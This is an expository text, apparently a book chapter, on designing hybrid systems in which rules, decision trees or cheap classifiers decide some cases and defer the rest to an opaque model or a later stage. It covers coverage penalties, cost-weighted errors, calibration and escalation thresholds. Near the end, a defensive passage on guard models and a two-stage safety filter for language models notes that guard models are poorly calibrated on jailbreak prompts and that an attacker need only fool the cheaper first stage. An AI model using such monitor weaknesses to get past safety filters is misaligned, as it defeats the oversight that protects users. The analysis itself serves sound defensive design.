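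Some policies limit how many cases the model may decide, for example to 40%, instead of setting a penalty for each case sent to it. Schwartz and colleagues show that searching with a penalty can then miss the best design. In their seven-case example, the designer can send no cases to the model and make three errors, send three and make two, send four and make one, or send all seven and make none. If the limit is three cases, sending three is best, but no penalty leads to that choice, because any penalty low enough to make sending three better than sending none makes sending four better still. They found much smaller gaps, or none, on many randomly generated datasets. Learning algorithms can apply the marginal test automatically, but a designer with a strict limit should also directly compare the designs that meet it.

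### When some errors cost more than others

The test works with costs in place of error rates. For a slice of $n$ cases, the average cost of a layer's mistakes is

$$
k = \frac{c_{FP} \times \text{false positives} + c_{FN} \times \text{false negatives}}{n},
$$

where $c_{FP}$ and $c_{FN}$ are the costs of one false positive and one false negative. The model should take the slice if its average cost plus $\lambda$ is less than the rule's average cost, with $\lambda$ now in money.

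Suppose a merchant receives 10,000 payments from returning customers, of which 100 are fraudulent. A rule that accepts them all makes 100 errors. The model stops 60 of the frauds but also blocks 200 legitimate payments, so it makes 240 errors. If a missed fraud costs the merchant $100 and a blocked legitimate payment costs $5, the rule's errors cost $10,000 ($1.00 per payment) and the model's cost $4,000 + $1,000 = $5,000 ($0.50 per payment). Despite making more errors, the model is cheaper whenever a missed fraud costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a blocked legitimate payment.

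The merchant can now estimate $\lambda$ as well. If working out the reasons for a disputed model decision takes $40 of staff time, and customers dispute one decision in 100, a readable decision saves about 40 cents on average. The model's total is then 90 cents per payment, still less than the rule's $1.00. If disputes were twice as common, the model's total would be $1.30 and the rule should keep the slice. When payments vary widely in size, adding up the actual losses is better than multiplying a count by an average cost.

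Which errors matter depends on how people use the results. In tests reported in *Combining a deep-learning-based approach…* (Zambetta, Razakamanana and colleagues, 2023), the final French data for 2018 and 2019 matched the centre's older method on 93.4% of certificates. But the system undercounted deaths from "other external causes" by 37%, which would have badly misled a researcher studying those deaths. For skin diseases, the system's errors cancelled out and the total was about right, which would be good enough for a national count but not for looking up individual deaths. In the 2023 data, the undercount of other external causes was down to 6.3%, after the centre had changed its models and was coding a much larger share of certificates by hand.

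### How rules change the cases that reach the model

Removing cases also changes the base rate, the share of target cases, such as fraud, among those that reach the model. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model raises 1,800 alerts, and 800 of them are correct. The table shows how the same model's results change when the bank puts one rule in front of it.

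| Rule in front of the model | Payments reaching the model | Share that are fraud | Alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1.0% | 1,800 | 44% |
| Accept 80,000 low-risk payments | 20,000 | 4.5% | 1,300 | 58% |
| Decline 600 payments from stolen cards | 99,400 | 0.4% | 1,225 | 20% |

The rule that accepts low-risk payments raises the precision of the model's alerts because most of its alerts on those payments were false. The bank avoids 450 false alerts but misses 50 frauds that the model would have caught. The stolen-card rule lowers the model's precision sharply because it removes the frauds that were easiest for the model to catch, but the system stops 20 more frauds with only five more false positives. A manager who judged the model by its precision might therefore order a retraining just after the system had improved.

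A rule can also disrupt the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the payments it scores at 0.10 turn out to be fraudulent. Suppose 1,000 payments have that score and 100 are fraudulent. A rule then accepts 600 of them, including 12 of the frauds. Of the 400 that still reach the model, 88 are fraudulent, or 22%. A score of 0.10 now corresponds to more than twice the risk, so a threshold that worked before may let too much fraud through.

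A standard correction for a new base rate multiplies the odds behind every score by the same factor. It assumes that the frauds and the legitimate payments reaching the model are each still a typical mix. A rule breaks that assumption because it removes particular kinds of payment. If the scores were accurate for every kind of payment before the rule, they would stay accurate after it, and the correction would distort them. It is safer to recalibrate the model on labelled payments that the rule leaves to it.

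The team may also want to retrain the model for the cases it now handles. Training only on the residual can cause overfitting when few cases remain, so Ferry and colleagues keep all the cases and give those in the residual more weight. After retraining, the team has to measure the model's error on the residual again.

### What labelled data the estimate needs

To compare a rule with a model on a slice, the designer needs the rule's answer, the model's answer and the correct answer for the same cases. Where rules already decide, running the model in shadow mode can supply its answers. The designer should use cases that played no part in writing the rules or training the model.

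Finding the correct answers usually takes the most work. A designer who only wants to know how the number of errors would change can label just the cases where the rule and the model disagree. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so moving the case changes nothing. For example, the rule and the model might disagree on 1,000 of the 80,000 easy cases, with the rule wrong on 700 and the model wrong on 300. The rule would then make 400 more errors than the model across all 80,000. The designer can estimate this difference from a random sample of the disagreements, but estimating the total error rate also requires labels for some cases where they agree.

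The sample should be random within each slice. Teams often have many labels for cases that looked difficult or important, because those were the cases people reviewed. Such labels help fix mistakes. Zambetta and colleagues found that hand-coding a certificate chosen for the network's low confidence improved accuracy 2.4 times as much as hand-coding a random one. But testing the network on those targeted certificates would make it look less accurate than it is. To measure its accuracy, the researchers excluded them, kept 332,183 certificates from random samples, and added the right proportion of certificates coded by the rules. For the 2023 data, the centre hand-coded about 47,000 certificates drawn at random from those the rules had rejected.

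Those random samples measure the network's error on the residual but not the error of the rules. The centre counts rule-coded certificates as correct because it is measuring agreement with its older method, which used the same rules. That makes sense for comparing years, but it can't show how often the rules are wrong. Boulet and colleagues describe a known flaw in which the rules can wrongly treat the French word "sur" ("on") as a statement of cause. Staff checked 936 certificates where this seemed likely and changed the underlying cause on 89% of them. In all, they checked 3,843 rule-coded certificates and changed the underlying cause on 39%, or about 1,500. These were mostly suspicious certificates, so 39% is far too high an estimate for all rule-coded certificates. The changes still show that the rules miscoded at least 0.4% of their certificates, and only a random sample of the unchecked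 ones would show how many mistakes remain. If the rules were wrong on 7.5% of the certificates they accept, as in Falissard and colleagues' test, the accuracy of the two layers together would fall from 91.5% to about 87%.

The labels may be wrong, especially on hard cases. Falissard and colleagues showed a medical expert 96 certificates on which their network disagreed with the official code. The expert sided with the network on 39, with the official code on 36 and with neither on 21. They also cite research in which two human coders agreed on as few as 70% of complex certificates. When people disagree that often, a difference of two percentage points between a rule and a model may reflect who labelled the cases. Having two people label each disputed case without seeing either system's answer gives some idea of how large this problem is.

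Sometimes the decision itself prevents the organisation from learning the correct answer. A bank that declines a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent, and a lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The organisation can approve a small random share of the cases that a rule would normally refuse, provided it can bear the loss and nobody else would be harmed. Otherwise, someone has to investigate a sample of refusals, for instance by contacting the cardholders.

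## Learning the rules and the boundary from data

In the examples so far, people wrote the rules and then checked which cases each rule should handle. An algorithm can also learn the rules from labelled cases. The algorithm sets the boundary at the same time, because a rule's conditions determine which cases it covers.

### What the algorithms minimise

Most of these algorithms look for the rules that give the lowest value of

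$$
E + \gamma K + \lambda (1 - C).
$$

As before, $E$ is the error rate of the whole system, $C$ is rule coverage and $\lambda$ is the penalty for leaving a case to the model. The new term adds a penalty $\gamma$ (gamma) for each of the $K$ rules. Wang and Lin instead count the conditions inside the rules, which penalizes a long rule more than a short one. Without some penalty for length, the algorithm could add long rules that each fit a few training cases by luck and fail on new ones.

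Suppose each rule costs 0.002 and $\lambda$ is 0.02. The algorithm compares three rule layers for the same model:

| Rule layer | System error | Cases left to the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 4.0% | 100% | 0.060 |
| Two rules | 4.2% | 40% | 0.054 |
| Ten rules | 4.5% | 10% | 0.067 |

The algorithm chooses the two rules because their total is lowest, although they add errors. If $\lambda$ were only 0.005, the first two totals would be 0.045 and 0.048, and the algorithm would leave every case to the model.

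Checking every possible rule layer would take far too long. In their experiments, Ferry and colleagues first used a standard program to list combinations of one or two conditions that held for at least 1% of the cases, and kept up to 300 as candidate rules. There are more than two trillion ways to pick and order five rules from 300. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that modern software often finds exact solutions in practice.

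The 1% floor makes an algorithm unlikely to find rules for rare exceptions, like the ones in the French rules for coding causes of death. People still have to write the rules for those exceptions.

### Searching by trial and error

Hybrid Rule Sets, the earliest of these methods, has one set of rules that predict "yes" and another that predict "no". If a case meets a rule in each set, the prediction is "yes". The algorithm works with an existing model and needs only that model's answers on the training cases, so a company can add rules to a model whose workings the supplier keeps secret.

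*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* describes the search. It starts with no rules and repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of three aims at random: fewer rules, higher coverage or fewer errors.
2. Make one change. For fewer rules, remove one; for higher coverage, add one. For fewer errors, pick a training case that the system gets wrong. If the model decided it, add a rule that gives the right answer. If a rule decided it, remove that rule or, when the right answer is "yes", perhaps add a "yes" rule that overrides it.
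3. Recalculate the total. Keep the change if the total falls. If it rises by an amount $d$, keep the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ is a "temperature" that falls during the search.

If a change raises the total by 0.01, the search keeps it 37% of the time when $T$ is 0.01, but almost never when $T$ is 0.001. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a rule layer that no single change would improve.

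The algorithm can also discard some rules before it starts. With 10,000 training cases and a penalty of 0.01 per rule, a rule that covers 50 cases can lower the error rate by at most 0.005, and the credit for covering those cases is less than 0.005. Together these are less than 0.01, so the rule can never offset its penalty.

The search may still miss the best rules. The same paper applied it to 51,228 online appeals for help with medical bills, to predict which would raise less than 10% of their target. A neural network using a week of daily data was right 96% of the time. When seven rules using only facts available at launch covered 82% of the appeals, the whole system's accuracy fell to 77%. On those appeals, the rules were wrong about 23 percentage points more often than the network, though they could be applied a week earlier.

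One of the seven rules, as printed, predicts failure for any appeal launched before the 18th of the month. Another predicts failure for appeals launched before the 6th that meet two further conditions. The first rule already covers those appeals, so the second never changes a decision. Removing it would have lowered the total that the search was minimizing, so the search had not reached the minimum. A person who reads the rules can notice the redundancy and ask why the day of the month should matter so much.

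Wang and Lin also tried replacing the rules with a weighted score, which adds up points for different features. The system answers "yes" above an upper threshold and "no" below a lower one, and sends the cases in between to the model. Training was much faster, taking about two and a half minutes instead of 42 on their largest dataset. But the scores generally used more features than the rules had conditions, and a small change to one weight can move the boundary for everyone.

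### How accuracy changes with coverage

Training the system with many values of $\lambda$ produces a series of designs. Plotting their accuracy against coverage gives a curve from the model alone, at zero coverage, to the simple layer alone, at full coverage. Wang and Lin drew these curves for four datasets. The census data record whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the juvenile data come from a survey about exposure to violence and delinquency. The other two record whether customers accept a coupon offered in their car and whether New York police frisk the people they stop.

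| Dataset | Opaque models alone | Trees and rules alone | Accuracy as coverage rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 85.6–86.2% | 80.6–85.0% | Almost flat up to 50% coverage |
| Juvenile | 90.3–90.4% | 88.1–88.6% | Flat up to 80%, then a rapid drop |
| Coupon | 70.3–77.4% | 65.4–67.8% | Steady fall |
| Stop-and-frisk | 69.5–70.2% | 67.2–67.9% | Steady fall |

On the census data, two rules covered 71.6% of the test cases. The rules and model together were right on 85.0% of all test cases, compared with 85.6% for the model alone. All of the lost accuracy comes from the cases the rules covered, where they made about eight more errors per 1,000 than the model would have. (The paper's caption for these rules mistakenly names the juvenile data.)

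That is a small loss for so much coverage, but an ordinary decision tree also scored 85.0% on these data, and all its decisions are readable. The tree could have almost 30 end points, whereas the two rules have nine conditions in total. A designer who accepts the longer tree doesn't need the opaque model here unless the last 0.6 points matter.

On the juvenile data, two rules covered 80% of the cases without lowering accuracy. The rules and model together were right on 90.6% of cases, against 90.4% for the model alone. The test set has only about 800 people, so the difference comes to one or two answers and isn't evidence that the rules improved accuracy.

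On the coupon and stop-and-frisk data, accuracy falls steadily as the rules cover more cases, but the loss is more serious on the coupon data. The best opaque model beats the best tree or rule list by almost ten points there, compared with only about two on the stop-and-frisk data.

*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* reports the highest coverage reached without losing accuracy: 89–91% for predicting credit-card defaults, 65–82% for reoffending, but only 10–26% for whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. No system used more than five rules. These are the best results from many settings, judged on the test data, so coverage would probably be somewhat lower on new cases.

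High coverage with no loss of accuracy can also mean that the task has very few positive cases. Schwartz and colleagues include a thyroid dataset in which 6.1% of patients are ill. Their trees were 93.9% accurate at full coverage, and the opaque model was 92.6% accurate. A single rule that called every patient healthy would also be 93.9% accurate. For a task like this, the designer should weight each error in the total by the harm it does, instead of using the error rate.

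### Controlling the coverage

Hybrid Rule Sets doesn't let users directly set a minimum coverage, such as requiring rules to decide at least half of the cases. Raising $\lambda$ encourages higher coverage, but Ferry and colleagues found that the same $\lambda$ could lead to very different coverage when they repeated the training with different random seeds. On the census data, coverage jumped from zero to about 50% when $\lambda$ was around 0.01.

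A jump in coverage makes sense if one rule covers half of the cases, because by the marginal test that rule is worth having only above a certain penalty for using the opaque model. The variation between seeds probably arises because many rule layers have nearly the same total but different coverage. This is an instance of the Rashomon effect, in which many models can predict about equally well while working quite differently inside.

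Companion Rule Lists, which Pan, Wang and Hara introduced in 2020, let the user choose the coverage after training. As Ferry and colleagues describe the method, the algorithm learns one ordered list of rules, and the user can cut the list after any rule and send the remaining cases to the opaque model. A list of three rules gives three hybrids with rising coverage. Because the user could choose any of these cuts, the algorithm searches for the list with the largest area under its accuracy-coverage curve.

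However, the user can cut the list only between rules, and one rule may cover many cases. Ferry and colleagues trained ten lists on COMPAS, the reoffending data from the earlier example. With half of them, a user who needed at least 50% coverage would have had to accept about 75%. With half of the lists trained on the census data, a user who needed 25% would have had to accept 50%.

HybridCORELS builds ordered rule lists one rule at a time and accepts a list as the best so far only if it covers a required minimum share of the training cases. To avoid checking trillions of lists, it calculates the lowest total of error rate and rule penalties that any extension of an unfinished list could reach. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, each rule adds a penalty of 0.001, and the best list so far has three rules and 60 errors, for a total of 0.063. An unfinished list has one rule, which already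 makes 70 errors. Adding rules can't undo those errors, and any extension has at least two rules, so its total is at least 0.072. The algorithm can therefore discard every extension without checking it.

If the search finishes, no other list of the same candidate rules has a lower total on the training data at the required coverage. That coverage is also guaranteed only on the training data, though coverage on the test data was very close to it in the experiments. A team can easily check coverage on its own recent cases, since measuring it doesn't require the correct answers.

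### Training the model first or the rules first

Hybrid Rule Sets and Companion Rule Lists first train the opaque model on all the cases and then fit rules around it. HybridCORELS can do the same or start with the rules.

When the model is trained first, the algorithm can choose rules that correct the model's mistakes on the training cases. An organisation can also keep a model it already has. However, the model's training doesn't concentrate on the cases it will end up deciding. A flexible model can also be almost perfect on its own training cases, so an algorithm that learns from those answers will underestimate the model's errors and leave too many cases to it. The team can avoid this by giving the algorithm the model's answers on cases that weren't used to train the model.

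When the rules are learned before the model, the algorithm has no model to compare them with. HybridCORELS therefore assumes that the future model will get every remaining case right, except where cases with identical inputs have different labels. No model can be right on all of those. Under this assumption, adding a rule can never reduce the errors, so the algorithm adds rules only until they reach the minimum coverage. The designer has to choose that minimum carefully because the algorithm won't add more rules once it is met.

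The model then trains on all the cases, but each residual case counts $e^{\alpha}$ times as much as a covered one. All cases count equally when $\alpha$ is 0, while residual cases count 2.7 times as much when it is 1 and 7.4 times as much when it is 2. With AdaBoost models, the 7.4-fold weight improved test accuracy on the residual in 93% of the experiments. The largest gain was 2.27 percentage points, in an experiment where the rules had to cover at least 95% of cases. Only about 5% of cases went to the model in that experiment, so the whole system gained only about 0.1 points. Very heavy weights sometimes made the model worse at high coverage, because it overfitted the few residual cases.

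Neither order was consistently better. On the census data and on US employment data, both versions of HybridCORELS reached 70% coverage with the same accuracy as the model alone. The rules-first version was more accurate than the model alone at some levels of coverage on COMPAS, but on the employment data it was less accurate than the other methods above 85% coverage.

The next table shows one design from each method for predicting whether a person in Texas has a job. Ferry and colleagues chose the designs with the highest test accuracy at 60–80% coverage on one split of the data, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

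| Method | Rules | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Rule Sets | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Companion Rule Lists | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, model first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |

Every design except the first contains a rule that predicts older women have no job. An algorithm that minimises only errors, rules and unexplained cases will use sex or age whenever this lowers the total. If the law or the organisation's policy forbids this, the designer has to remove sex and age from the candidate rules before the search.

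### Whether there is a best coverage

Ferry and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect the best coverage to lie between 0 and 1. Each layer learns from a limited number of cases, and with too few it may fit them by chance. They derive an upper bound on the probability that the hybrid's error rate exceeds a given level. The bound depends on the coverage, the number of training cases and the number of different models that each layer could represent. In their example, the simple layer is a decision tree that classifies each case by three yes-or-no features chosen from 200, which allows about $3 \times 10^{18}$ different trees.

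In this example, the bound is tightest when the rules cover an intermediate share of cases. That share falls as the opaque model becomes more complex, because a complex model needs more cases to avoid overfitting. With more training data, the rules can cover a larger share, because a smaller fraction of the data is enough to train the opaque model.

Ferry and colleagues warn practitioners to take the result "with a grain of salt". The bound is loose, so the coverage where it is tightest isn't necessarily the best one to use. They also assume that some hybrid of the chosen kind makes no errors, which is rarely true on real data. The bound has no useful value at a coverage of exactly 0, so it can't prove that a hybrid beats the opaque model alone. They advise training designs at many levels of coverage and measuring each one.

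### Decision trees that can defer

A decision tree can also serve as the rule layer. Each case follows a path of questions to an end point, or leaf, which either gives an answer or defers to the model. Schwartz and colleagues compare three ways to build such a tree around an existing model.

The simplest method, CART-and-convert, first builds a tree with CART, a standard algorithm from 1984. CART chooses the question that best separates the labels, then does the same within each branch, without using the opaque model. Once the tree is complete, the marginal test determines which leaves should defer to the model. PI-CART also chooses one question at a time, but uses the model's answers to make each choice. PI-Branches searches for the tree with the lowest total of errors, leaves and deferred cases.

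The researchers intended the conversion method only as a baseline, but it did about as well as the other two. They scored each method by its average accuracy across all levels of coverage. Averaged over 15 datasets, the three methods' scores were within 0.60 percentage points of one another. On ten of the datasets, the gap was below 1.2 points. The larger gaps, of up to 10.9 points, were on small datasets and did not consistently favour any method. The widest was on a set of 208 sonar recordings, where each test recording accounts for about 1.6 points of accuracy.

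Exact search gains so little partly because the best tree for the training data may not be the best for new cases. Schwartz and colleagues also compared the methods on error plus a penalty for deferred cases. On this measure, exact search was 0.0046 better than the converted tree on the training data but 0.0034 worse on the test data.

In theory, if the opaque model is equally accurate everywhere, it doesn't matter which cases it receives, so the tree should hand over the leaves where its own predictions are least accurate. An ordinary tree already separates its accurate leaves from its inaccurate ones.

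Schwartz and colleagues use this idea to bound how much a better tree could gain. Let $R$ be the error rate of the ordinary tree if it never defers, $R^*$ the error rate of the best possible tree that never defers, and $c$ the loss from deferring a case, which is the model's error rate plus $\lambda$.

- The converted tree costs no more than $R$ or $c$, whichever is smaller, because it could defer nothing or everything.
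- In any leaf, the more common label is wrong at most half of the time. If $c$ is below one half, deferring can therefore shrink a leaf's cost to no less than $2c$ times its old value, and even the best tree costs at least $2cR^*$.
- The gap between the two is widest when $c = R$, where it is $R(1 - 2R^*)$.

If both trees have an error rate of 5%, for example, a better tree could gain at most 4.5 percentage points. If the ordinary tree is as good as the best one, the limit peaks at 12.5 points, at an error rate of 25%. These limits are much larger than the 0.60 points in the experiments, so the theorem explains only part of the result.

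### When converting an ordinary tree fails

The limit grows if the model is much better on some cases than on others. Schwartz and colleagues built an artificial dataset to show what can go wrong. It has a yes-or-no flag that is unrelated to the correct answer. The model is always right when the flag is on and guesses when it is off, so it is right 75% of the time. Twelve other features give noisy clues to the answer, and a tree using them can be right at most 75% of the time.

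CART gains nothing by splitting on the flag, because the flag does not help predict the answer. A tree without that split can't do better than 75%, however many cases it defers. A tree that splits on the flag can defer exactly the cases the model always gets right, and so reach up to 87.5% with half of the decisions still readable. PI-CART and exact search both used the flag and clearly beat the converted tree.

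The researchers have not found a real dataset where this happens. A team can look for it in its own system by comparing the model's accuracy across slices of the data. The pattern is most likely where the model has information that the rules lack, such as a customer's full purchase history.

Picking one question at a time also fails when no single question helps. For example, if the answer is "yes" exactly when two features match, neither feature is useful alone, so CART has no good first question. The MONK problems, three small artificial datasets, test this kind of weakness. On the second, exact search scored 72.5% and the converted trees 52–54%.

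The average over 15 datasets leaves out the MONK problems and the two largest datasets in the comparison. Exact search ran out of memory on those two, the larger of which has only 10,459 cases, far fewer than a bank would have. For most teams, converting an ordinary tree is therefore a sensible first attempt, and exact search is worth trying on a small dataset if the ordinary tree does badly.

The choice between a tree and a list of rules also seems to matter little. Frost and colleagues, in 2024 work on coverage and accuracy guarantees, proposed lists that defer every case no rule covers. They compared the largest list and the largest converted tree whose error stayed within half a percentage point of the model's. The list did better, but the two could differ in coverage. Schwartz and colleagues repeated the comparison at equal coverage and found differences of at most 0.4 points on the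 four largest datasets.

A readable tree may also depend on inputs from an opaque model. In another experiment, Schwartz and colleagues used a tree to identify 200 species of bird from photographs. The tree tested features such as the colour of the bill. It classified a green kingfisher but deferred a similar bird with a grey back to the model, which correctly identified it as a belted kingfisher. The tree classified 57% of the photographs with no loss of accuracy compared with a standard design that used a small neural network instead of the tree. But another neural network had to extract the features from each photograph. Someone who replays a decision can follow the tree's tests but can't see why that network labelled a bill as black.

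### Meeting a strict limit

All of these designs depend on a penalty for deferred cases. The seven-case example in the previous section showed that choosing a design this way can miss the best one that meets a strict limit. Schwartz and colleagues added more cases to that example and made the resulting loss of accuracy approach 25 percentage points.

Once a tree is complete, a designer can calculate exactly which leaves to defer. Each leaf has a size, its share of the cases, and a value, the number of errors that deferring it would remove. The task is to find the set of leaves with the highest total value whose total size fits within the limit. This is the knapsack problem, and a typical tree has few enough leaves for a computer to solve it.

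Schwartz and colleagues compared this exact choice with the price-based one on 13 datasets, using trees of different depths. The exact choice raised the average score by less than 0.3 percentage points. It helped least with the deepest trees, probably because many small leaves can get closer to a limit than a few large ones can.

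## Setting escalation thresholds in a cascade of classifiers

In the learned rule lists and trees, a case left the readable layer when no rule covered it or when it reached a leaf marked for deferral. In a cascade, an early stage usually gives each case a score instead, and a threshold on that score determines whether the early answer stands or the case goes on to a slower, more resource-intensive stage. The designer still has to work out which cases are worth passing on, but has only the score to tell them apart.

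### Chow's rule

Chow's rule uses a threshold of $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the loss from rejecting and an error has a loss of 1. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1 - p$, which is less than $\lambda$ when $p$ exceeds $1 - \lambda$.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2. Applied to payments, the rule classifies a payment as fraud if its probability of fraud is above 0.8 and as legitimate if it is below 0.2. In between, it rejects the payment, meaning that it leaves it unclassified. Payments with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 are treated the same, so a team doesn't need to estimate exact probabilities. It can instead train one classifier to detect whether the probability is above 0.8 and another to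 detect whether it is above 0.2. If only the second classifier gives a positive result, the system rejects the case.

When errors have different costs, the system should escalate a case if the expected loss from its best answer is at least the cost of escalating. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives this rule in its general form. In the earlier example, a missed fraud costs $100 and a blocked legitimate payment costs $5. Suppose an analyst who is always right costs $2 per payment. If the probability of fraud is $p$, accepting costs $100p$ on average and declining costs $5(1-p)$. Accepting is cheapest when $p$ is below 2%, declining is cheapest when it is above 60%, and the analyst should see everything in between.

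*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a similar policy for content moderation. A small model estimates the probability that a language model has classified a post correctly, and the policy weighs the cost of an undetected error against the cost of human review. If an error costs $20 and a review costs $1, a person should check every decision with less than a 95% chance of being right.

Chow also found that one can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone. If a team lowers its threshold from 0.90 to 0.88 and the system answers 1,000 more cases, each of those cases has a 10–12% chance of being wrong. The team should therefore expect about 110 more errors, and it needs no labels to work this out. The calculation fails if the scores aren't true probabilities.

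### When a confidence threshold is enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule for two stages is to escalate a case $x$ when

$$
p_2(x) - p_1(x) > \lambda,
$$

where $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ are the probabilities that stage one and stage two are right about it, and $\lambda$ is the cost of running stage two. This is the earlier marginal test applied to single cases instead of slices. If stage two is always right, it reduces to Chow's rule.

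Nobody knows $p_2(x)$ without running stage two, which would defeat the purpose of the cascade. Most cascades therefore use only stage one's confidence and escalate any case where it falls below a threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this loses nothing if ranking cases by stage one's confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the gap between the stages. As with the trees that defer, this condition holds when stage two is equally accurate on every case.

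This is not always true. Suppose a system identifies three equally common kinds of bird from photographs and can escalate only a third of the photographs.

| Photographs | Stage one is right | Stage two is right | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| Sharp, rare species | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Sharp, common species | 97% | 98% | 1 point |

A confidence threshold escalates the blurred photographs, because stage one's confidence is lowest on them, and this raises overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Escalating the photographs of rare species instead would raise it by almost 12 points.

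Jitkrittum and colleagues produced failures of this kind in three experiments with image classifiers. In the first, the second model had trained mainly on dogs, but the confidence threshold still escalated pictures of other things to it. In the second, they gave random labels to the training images of some classes, so neither model could do well on those classes and escalating them wasted computation. In the third, some classes had few training images but were as common as the others in the test set, and the larger second model did better on them.

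Their remedy was a small network that uses stage one's output to predict how much better stage two would do. It beat the confidence threshold in all three settings, but when stage two was a good generalist, the network gained little or nothing over the threshold. It could also overfit, even with two small hidden layers, so a team that trains one should test it on fresh cases.

### When confidence misleads

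A confidence threshold can't catch a case that stage one gets wrong with high confidence, because that case never reaches stage two. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to detect unsafe requests or answers. Several gave most of their predictions a confidence between 90% and 100%. The paper grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. Even the best model for requests had a gap of 14.4 percentage points. On requests disguised by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the same model still classified well but its gap was 34.9 points. These models are now old, but a team can run the same test on a current one.

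Poor calibration matters most when the threshold comes from a cost calculation like Chow's. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides the raw scores by a constant. With two classes, this changes the confidence values but not the order of the cases, so a team that always escalates the least confident 10% would escalate the same cases as before. For the same reason, the correction can't identify mistakes made with high confidence. To find those, the team has to label a random sample of the cases that stage one kept.

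A score may predict the current model's mistakes well and still be a poor guide to escalation. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compares escalating by score with escalating the same number of cases at random. The gain over random escalation depends on how well the score predicts whether the current model is right, minus how well it predicts whether the next model is right. A score that mainly measures how hard a question is will predict both, so using it will escalate many questions that the next model also gets wrong.

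Difficulty shared across models helps explain why cascades of more than two models rarely do better than two-model ones. Bouchard built cascades from eight language models and tested them on five benchmarks with nine kinds of score. Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and added at most 0.43 points in the rest. In simulations with a score that accurately reflected only the current model's mistakes, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. The gains disappeared when the score was equally accurate but also reflected shared difficulty.

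A designer who uses several stages should set the thresholds together. Bouchard shows that, at the best settings, the last case escalated at each threshold adds the same accuracy per dollar spent on later stages. If this gain per dollar is three times as high at one threshold as at another, the system should escalate more cases at the first and fewer at the second.

Escalating cases to a later stage sometimes lowers accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that look for false statements in the output of language models. The strongest judge came first, and weaker ones received its least confident cases. For three of the five types of error, accuracy peaked when the first judge escalated 20–30% of its cases. For another type, every escalation rate tested lowered accuracy.

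*JevCascade* (2026) reports better results from cascades that pass cases to a larger model. On seven datasets, they matched the accuracy of a still larger model with at most 6.3 units of computation instead of 11. But the confidence gate didn't beat random escalation on every dataset, and the paper recommends testing the gate for each model and dataset before using it. Random escalation is an easy comparison for any team to run.

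### Choosing a threshold from a small sample

The team usually has to pick its threshold from a few labelled cases on which it has run both stages. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model called JEV judges outputs and passes uncertain cases to a larger one. The researchers look for the threshold that escalates least while losing no more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with the larger model. Their stricter version also allows for chance. It requires

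$$
\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02,
$$

where $\bar d$ is the average change in accuracy, $s$ is its standard deviation across cases and $n$ is the number of cases.

Suppose that in 100 cases the cascade gets two wrong that the larger model got right, and gains none. The average change is −2 points, which just passes without the allowance for chance. But $s$ is about 0.14, so the left-hand side is −4.3 points and the threshold fails. The paper reports the same two figures for a threshold of 0.9 in one of its tests. There, the stricter version raised the threshold to 0.95, and the cascade lost nothing.

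When the sample contains no changes, $s$ is zero and the formula makes no allowance for chance, so it is less strict than it looks. If the true loss were 3%, a sample of 100 would still show no losses about one time in 20. A team that can tolerate only very rare losses needs many more than 100 labels.

### A two-stage safety filter

Many safety filters around language models escalate only requests that seem harmful. The language model answers any request that stage one doesn't flag. Stage two checks the flagged requests, and the system refuses only those whose flags stage two upholds. Suppose stage one flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and stage two upholds the flag on 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

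| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stage one flags | 9,900 | 50,000 |
| Stage two upholds, and the system refuses | 9,405 | 500 |
| Share refused | 94.05% | 0.05% |

If the system refused everything stage one flagged, it would turn away one harmless request in 20, but with stage two it turns away only one in 2,000. Many false alarms from stage one are therefore acceptable, and its threshold should be low enough to catch nearly everything harmful.

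Stage one's catch rate also limits the whole system's. The 100 harmful requests it misses never reach stage two, so even a perfect second stage would bring the total to only 99%. If stage one caught 80%, the total could not exceed 80%, and an attacker would need to fool only the cheaper classifier. In this example, though, stage two misses 495 harmful requests and stage one only 100, so stage two is the better one to improve first.

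Multiplying the rates is exact here because stage two's figures are for the requests it receives. A team that has tested each stage separately on all requests can't multiply the results unless the stages' errors are independent. Suppose stage two wrongly flags 1% of all harmless requests when tested alone. If the errors are independent, the system refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. But both stages may wrongly flag the same requests, such as chemistry homework. If stage one flags every harmless request that stage two would flag, the system refuses 1%, which is 20 times the estimate.

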